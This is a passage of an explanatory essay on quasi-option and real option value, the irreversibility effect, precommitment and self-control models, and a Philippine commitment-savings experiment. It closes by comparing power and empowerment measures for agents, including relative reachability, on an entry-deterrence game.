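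That criticism is fair if an investor compares the quasi-option value with the gain over never building. Fisher and Hanemann's tax avoids this mistake. It subtracts the quasi-option value, 227, from 600 and compares the remaining 373 with the 545 from deciding now to build next year, which correctly favors waiting. But an investor has to calculate the value of waiting, 773, to find the 227, and could simply compare 773 with 600. Traeger thinks the real option value gives the simpler decision rule, and that the quasi-option and simple option values together show more clearly what the investor gains by learning and loses by waiting.

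### When learning more does not favour caution

The *irreversibility effect* is the tendency to choose more flexible actions now if one expects better information later. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that it always holds for an all-or-nothing choice like the valley. Better information can't change the value of acting irreversibly now or lower the value of waiting, so if waiting was best with poor information, it is still best with better information.

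Many decisions are about how much to do. Epstein considered a planner who can convert any share of some farmland into highways now and convert more later, but can't turn highways back into farms. Under his assumptions about benefits, a planner who expects better information builds fewer highways now. Similarly, a producer who can order machines early at a low price or late at a higher one orders fewer early when expecting better information.

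The effect can fail in saving decisions. Money spent can no longer be invested, so consumption is irreversible and saving more keeps more options open. Suppose a person spreads their wealth over three periods and gives each period's well-being equal weight. Savings from the first period keep their value until the second, and savings from the second either quadruple or shrink to a quarter by the third, with equal chances. The table applies Epstein's model to this case and shows how much of their wealth the person saves in the first period, depending on whether they will learn the return before deciding how much to save in the second.

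| Relative risk aversion | Saved if they won't learn the return | Saved if they will |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. Information makes saving more attractive, since the person can take advantage of a high return, but it also makes them better off later, so they can afford to spend more now. In Epstein's model, the second effect is stronger whenever relative risk aversion is above 1.

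Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a similar question about a product that may turn out to be harmful. They found that expected scientific progress justifies using less of the product now only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people save resources. For the utility functions in the table, with relative risk aversion α and consumption c, prudence is (1 + α)/c and absolute risk aversion is α/c. The condition becomes 1 + α > 2α, or α < 1, which matches Epstein's result for savings.

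Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that such conditions are sufficient for the effect but not necessary, so it holds more often than the earlier work suggested. They accept that the effect fails for some savers, but attribute this to a strong wish for steady consumption, not to risk aversion. The usual utility functions tie these two preferences together. In simulations that separated them, better information never reduced saving if people were willing enough to shift consumption between periods, however much they disliked risk. Ordinary project appraisal avoids this problem because it adds up discounted benefits.

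The other failure that Narain and colleagues accept comes from an artificial example by Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont, in which benefits rise and fall in waves. In part of the range, more flexibility makes information less valuable. A related paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, states that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

In another of Epstein's examples, the disagreement is about what flexibility means. A firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after learning more. Epstein found that better information can lead the firm to buy more machines or fewer. Narain and colleagues reply that buying more or buying fewer can be the flexible choice. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm with few machines can produce a wider range of quantities, and if they can't, a firm with many machines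 can. They measure options by the quantities the firm can produce. If they measured options by the number of workers it can hire, every choice of machines would be equally flexible.

The argument for waiting also depends on information arriving whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann agree with critics that the case for development is stronger if only development produces the information, as when an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. But they think the main uncertainty is more often about the environment, and biologists can study a valley's plants without developing it. Even if a little development reveals everything, the planner still has reason to leave most of the valley alone.

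In climate policy, both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but a lost ice sheet may be impossible to restore, and damage can increase while governments wait for better science. A government can't decide which loss to avoid just by applying the principle that irreversible acts deserve extra caution.

### What official guidance recommends

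*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, recommends a stricter test for irreversible projects. Conventional analysis approves development if it is worth more than preserving the land permanently. The stricter test also requires development to be worth more than waiting and then choosing the better course. In the valley, development is worth 90, permanent preservation 75 and waiting 100, so development passes the conventional test but fails the stricter one.

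The chapter is less consistent about what to call the gain. It cites Traeger's finding that quasi-option value and real option value are distinct, but its conclusion treats them as the same. It defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the larger of the values of developing now and preserving for good. For the valley that is 100 − 90 = 10, which Traeger would call the real option value. An analyst who follows the OECD and one who follows Traeger would both preserve the valley, but the first would report a quasi-option value of 10 and the second 20.

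The chapter also warns analysts not to add quasi-option value to a project's accounts as if it were another benefit, like recreation. If an analyst calculates that waiting is worth 100, that figure already includes the gain from learning, so adding a quasi-option value of 20 would count the gain twice. Fisher and Hanemann agree that quasi-option value isn't a separate benefit if the analysis allows for future learning.

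Few researchers have estimated how large these values are in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than how one valued the forests' global benefits and growing scarcity. Researchers surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa and estimated that the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvement, though the sample was small and the questions were hypothetical.

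### Pricing options instead of counting them

Counting options would also favour waiting in the factory example, but it would do so whatever the prices were. An investor who builds now will own a factory next year, while one who waits can still choose whether to own one. Waiting therefore gives two options instead of one, or one bit of empowerment instead of zero.

Suppose the chance that the price will fall to 100 is only 1%. The option of not building still adds one to the count of options, but the investor would almost never use it. It has a 1% chance of avoiding a loss of 500 next year, so it is worth about 5 today. Waiting still costs 55, so the investor should build now. Waiting is better only if the chance of a fall is above about 12%, where the option's value today, 0.12 × 500/1.1, equals the cost of waiting.

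An option can be worth a lot even if the decision maker will rarely use it. Suppose the preserved valley has a one in fifty chance of being worth 2,000 and is otherwise worth 10. Its average value is about 50, lower than before, but waiting is worth 20 + 0.02 × 2,000 + 0.98 × 60, or about 119, compared with 90 for developing now. The planner should therefore wait, even though they will probably develop the valley later. A measure that counts only options with a good chance of being used would miss the value of this one.

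An option's price therefore depends on how likely the option is to be useful and how much it would then be worth. Kreps's formula for uncertain tastes likewise multiplies the chance of each taste by its strength. The original form of relative reachability, the penalty for irreversible acts by artificial agents, gives every lost state the same weight, so it would treat the loss of the factory's escape from a price fall and the loss of the valley's rare plant alike.

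The planner also needs to know the probabilities and payoffs. The examples provide them, but the OECD chapter notes that the scale, timing and probability of catastrophic climate change may all be unknown. In that case nobody can calculate the price of waiting, although waiting may provide better information about the probabilities.

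## When does an agent gain by having fewer options?

An investor never loses by being able to wait, because nobody has to use an option. The same reasoning covers any lone agent with a fixed goal. Let v(x) be the value to the agent of option x. If the agent always picks the best option in a set A, then adding an option y to the set gives it

max(max over x in A of v(x), v(y))

which is at least as much as before. In a world with many steps, the agent can follow any policy it could have followed before and leave the new action unused. Since this is true for each goal separately, it is also true on average for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal, such as Kreps's diner.

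The argument assumes that the agent finds the best option without using resources or making mistakes, and that adding y leaves the value of every other option unchanged. Fewer options can be better when either assumption fails.

### Costs and mistakes

The agent that settles in the best of n rooms with random rewards gets n/(n + 1) on average. If it must first look into every room and loses 0.01 of reward for each, it ends with an average of n/(n + 1) − 0.01n. This is highest for nine rooms, at 0.81, and falls to 0.76 for nineteen. But an agent that can skip rooms could look into nine and ignore the rest, so extra options do harm here only if the agent can't ignore them.

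An agent that makes mistakes can also gain by having fewer options. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, a person who chooses less accurately from longer lists had the most power with nineteen options, so cutting the list from a hundred options to nineteen would increase that person's power.

### When a rival reacts

Suppose a firm has a market to itself and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival enters, the incumbent can either share the market or start a price war.

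| What happens | Incumbent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Rival enters, incumbent accommodates | 4 | 3 |
| Rival enters, incumbent fights | 1 | −2 |

Once the rival has entered, the incumbent does better by accommodating, which gives it 4 instead of 1. The rival can work this out, so it enters and the incumbent ends with 4. Suppose the incumbent can no longer accommodate, perhaps because it has signed contracts to sell at very low prices if anyone enters. The rival would then lose 2 by entering, so it stays out and the incumbent ends with 10.

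The argument about lone agents still holds once the rival has entered, because an incumbent that can only fight then gets 1 instead of 4. The incumbent gains because the rival moves earlier and takes the missing option into account. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described tactics of this kind as a voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls continually seeing the idea at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

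His main example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe a buyer who merely claims that $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would now leave him $1,001 worse off than not buying, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or keep the house. A $3,000 bet would be too small, because the buyer would still gain at any price below $17,000.

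This works only under certain conditions, which also apply to the entry game:

- The other side must see the sacrifice before it acts. If the rival doesn't know that the incumbent can only fight, it enters, and the incumbent gets 1 instead of 4.
- The other side must believe it. If the rival thinks there is a probability p that the incumbent really can't accommodate, it expects 3 − 5p from entering, so it stays out only if p is above 0.6.
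- The sacrifice must be irreversible. An incumbent that could cancel its contracts would do so as soon as the rival entered, and the rival would know this.

The incumbent also has to consider that the tactic may fail. If binding itself keeps the rival out with probability q, the incumbent's expected payoff is 10q + (1 − q), which is more than 4 only if q is above one third.

Contracts are often easier to undo than they look. In the house example, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party will accept, because the buyer won't pay more than $16,000 while the bet stands, so the bet would otherwise bring in nothing. Schelling suggests that the buyer bet with many people at once, so that finding and paying them all costs the seller too much.

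Both sides can also bind themselves. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter in a culture where a certain oath is absolutely binding. If the buyer swears to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller's oath to take no less than $19,000 is still in the mail, there is no sale, even if both would have preferred any price in between to no deal.

Giving up options can also make a threat credible when carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it. The incumbent would rather not fight, so its threat to fight is not credible while it can still back down. Schelling compares giving up that choice with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who was last able to prevent an accident. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other driver sees it, the other has to give way. An army that burns the bridges behind it likewise leaves its opponent to decide whether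 there will be a costly battle.

Giving up an option can also protect someone from other people's threats. Schelling mentions numbered traffic tickets that officers can't erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer be talked or frightened out of issuing the ticket. Some trucks carried signs stating that the driver didn't control the lock. At Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors could not change a grade after recording it, so students had nothing to gain by pressing them.

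### When one's later self disagrees

The person who reacts can be the same person at a later date. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), someone plans their future consumption and weights each date by how far away it is. As time passes, the dates get closer and their weights change, so the best plan may change even if nothing unexpected has happened.

Suppose a person gives a benefit a weight of 1 if it comes now, 0.6 if it comes in one month, and 0.5 if it comes in two. They can have 200 next month or 300 the month after. Today, the two options are worth 200 × 0.6 = 120 and 300 × 0.5 = 150, so they plan to wait for the 300. A month later, the options are worth 200 and 300 × 0.6 = 180, so they take the 200. Strotz proved that a person who keeps reconsidering will follow the original plan only if the weights fall by the same proportion with each unit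 of delay. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, the person would prefer to wait both times.

Someone who foresees the problem can *precommit* by removing the option of taking the 200 or attaching a penalty to it. Judged today, precommitting is worth 150 − 120 = 30. The other strategy, *consistent planning*, is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow, which here means taking the 200. Strotz's examples of precommitment include savings clubs with poor rates of return and his own choice to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner.

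A penalty has to be larger than what the person would gain by taking the money early. A month from now that gain will be 20, so a penalty of 30 will stop them. With a penalty of 10, they will take the money anyway and pay the penalty, which leaves them worse off than if they had not tried to bind themselves.

Strotz thought that people don't precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. Suppose that in an emergency, having the 200 next month would be worth 400, as valued today. Locking the money away then gains 30 if there is no emergency and loses 250 if there is, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an emergency is below about 11%.

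Whether precommitment counts as a gain depends on whose judgement one accepts, since the person who wants the 200 next month loses by it. Strotz saw a person over time as a series of different individuals, so he thought the usual principle of respecting a consumer's choice had no clear meaning here. He suggested trusting people's judgement about dates that are not close, and letting them bind themselves if the restriction began a couple of years later.

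Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, avoid this difficulty with a model in which the person's preferences never change. In their example, someone choosing a restaurant in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but knows that a hamburger will be tempting at noon. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u measures how good a dish would be if it were the only one on offer, and v measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the dish with the highest u + v. If another dish on the menu is more tempting, the self-control needed to resist it makes the person worse off.

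Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 1 and v = 3. The vegetarian meal alone is worth 5 and the hamburger alone is worth 1. With both on the menu, the person chooses the vegetarian meal, because 5 is more than 1 + 3. But adding the hamburger lowers the menu's value to 5 − 3 = 2, even though the person doesn't eat it. If the hamburger's v were 6, the person would choose it, and the menu would be worth 1, the same as the hamburger alone.

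Three of the model's four axioms extend the usual assumptions of expected utility theory to menus. The new one, Set Betweenness, is

if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

If menu A is at least as good as menu B, a person without temptation or uncertainty finds A ∪ B as good as A. Set Betweenness allows the combined menu to be worse than A but never better, and Kreps's preference for flexibility allows the reverse. Kreps's diner, who valued a menu with both steak and salad above a menu with only one of them, therefore violates Set Betweenness.

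Gul and Pesendorfer accept that real temptation may also violate the axiom. Someone might resist chips or cake alone but find it harder to resist both, so a menu that includes both is worse than a menu that includes only one of them. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the axiom rules out plausible kinds of temptation like this one, and they propose other axioms in its place. Gul and Pesendorfer kept the axiom so that any difference from the standard model would come from temptation alone.

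### A savings account with a lock

If people gain by limiting themselves, some should accept a restriction that brings no other benefit. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. Their account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, but clients couldn't withdraw money until they reached a chosen date or balance. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, a death in the family, and moving away, which reduced the risk that, in Strotz's view, put people off.

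The researchers randomly assigned 4,001 current or former clients to three groups. Half were to be offered the account, a quarter were to get a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and a quarter were to get no visit. The analysis covers the 1,777 people who completed a survey beforehand, with 842, 466 and 469 in the three groups, respectively. Marketers reached 710 of the 842, and 202 of those 710 (28%) opened the account.

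Survey respondents said whether they would prefer 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, and later whether they would prefer 200 in six months or 300 in seven. About 27% were more patient about the distant choice, as in Strotz's model. Women who answered this way were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, although that estimate was significant only at the 10% level. For men, the difference was about 5 points and could easily have been due to chance.

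After a year, average balances in the first group had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of people who received no visit. This was about four fifths of the average starting balance, but it too was significant only at the 10% level. The first group's average gain was 288 pesos larger than that of people who had only been encouraged to save, but this difference was not statistically significant. The share of people whose savings rose is stronger evidence, because a few very large deposits can't distort it. That share was 10 percentage points higher in the first group than among people who received no visit and 6 points higher than among those who were only encouraged, and both differences were significant.

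Half of the new accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, so a minority of clients probably accounted for most of the gain. But clients seemed content with the restriction. Of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year, clients renewed 109 and left the money in.

The restriction may also have protected money from relatives. In *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin report that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered the account. A wife who cannot withdraw her savings can't be pressed to hand them over, and in that case the account works more like Schelling's traffic ticket than like Strotz's precommitment.

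A later Philippine savings account had fixed instalments, and clients chose the penalty for missing them. *When Commitment Fails*, an evaluation of that account, found a large average rise in bank savings but asked whether people choose the right contract. Savings can rise on average even if some clients choose penalties too small to keep them paying.

### What an agent can force

When others act, "reachable" can mean that an outcome may happen or that the agent can guarantee it whatever they do. Suppose a hall has doors to a library and a kitchen, and a guard can keep one door locked at a time. Both rooms are possible destinations. If the guard locks a door first and the agent then sees which one is open, the agent can always leave the hall, but it can't guarantee reaching either particular room. The hall is therefore the only single room it can guarantee, although it can also guarantee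 ending up somewhere in the set {library, kitchen}. If the guard instead waits and locks whichever door the agent approaches, the agent can't leave the hall.

The reliability of a target can include an opponent. With n steps left, and an opponent who chooses action b after seeing the agent's action a,

r_n(s) = max over a of min over b of Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) r_{n−1}(s′)

If the opponent moves first and the agent sees the move, the order of the maximum and minimum is reversed. Replacing the minimum with a second maximum gives the chance of success if the other person helps. Replacing it with an average over what the other person is likely to do treats that person as part of the environment and gives the ordinary formula for reliability. A chess program that counts legal moves doesn't need to model the opponent's behavior only because the opponent replies after the single step it counts.

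*Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets, 2006) uses the same distinction to compare the freedom people have in different *game forms*. A game form lists the players, their options and the outcome of every combination of choices, but leaves out the players' preferences. The Max rule ranks game forms by the best outcome a person might get. The MaxMin rule ranks them by the best outcome the person can guarantee.

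In Bervoets's example, a considerate non-smoker can eat in a restaurant that bans smoking or in one with a smoking area. She likes others to be able to smoke a little, but heavy smoking spoils her meal. The restaurant with a smoking area may give her the best outcome, so Max ranks it higher. It also exposes her to heavy smokers, whom she can't stop, so MaxMin ranks the smoke-free restaurant higher. Giving somebody else another option can therefore never reduce a person's freedom under Max or increase it under MaxMin. Bervoets finds both results too extreme, since other people's freedom of speech can bring a person good ideas or insults.

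Under both rules, a person's freedom never falls when they gain an option, so neither rule can show a gain from commitment. Bervoets deliberately left out other people's preferences because he thought a person's freedom shouldn't change when only the neighbours' tastes do. But the incumbent's gain depends on those preferences, since the rival stays out only because it dislikes losing 2.

### Scoring the entry game

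The table compares an incumbent that can choose its reply with one that can only fight. Empowerment is measured after the rival has entered.

| Measure | Can accommodate or fight | Can only fight |
|---|---|---|
| Profit the incumbent ends with | 4 | 10 |
| Best profit that may happen (Max) | 10 | 10 |
| Best profit it can guarantee (MaxMin) | 4 | 1 |
| Replies open after entry | 2 | 1 |
| Empowerment after entry, in bits | 1 | 0 |
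| Average optimal value | 0.58 | 0.50 |

None of the measures rises with the profit. If the calculation holds the rival's behaviour fixed, they can't rise, because removing an action can't increase the most information an agent's choices can carry or the best reward it can get for any goal.

The figures for average optimal value account for the rival's response. Suppose each of the three outcomes has an independent random value to the incumbent, uniform between 0 and 1, and the rival knows these values. Half the time, the incumbent prefers fighting to accommodating, so the rival stays out and the incumbent gets 1/2 on average. The other half of the time, the rival enters and the incumbent gets the better of fighting and accommodating, which is worth 2/3 on average. The overall average is 7/12, or about 0.58. An incumbent that can only fight always keeps the rival out and gets 1/2 on average.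 Of the six possible orderings of the three outcomes, losing the option to accommodate helps the incumbent in one, which is the ordering in the example, hurts it in two, and makes no difference in three.

Both measures can still rise when an agent gains the ability to bind itself. If the incumbent can decide, before the rival moves, whether to give up the option of accommodating, its average optimal value rises from 0.58 to 0.625. Its empowerment at that moment rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or 1.58, because keeping the rival out becomes a third outcome it can reliably produce. Calculating either figure requires knowing how the rival will respond. An agent that moves towards whichever state has the most empowerment would still never use the ability, because binding itself would leave it with 0 bits.
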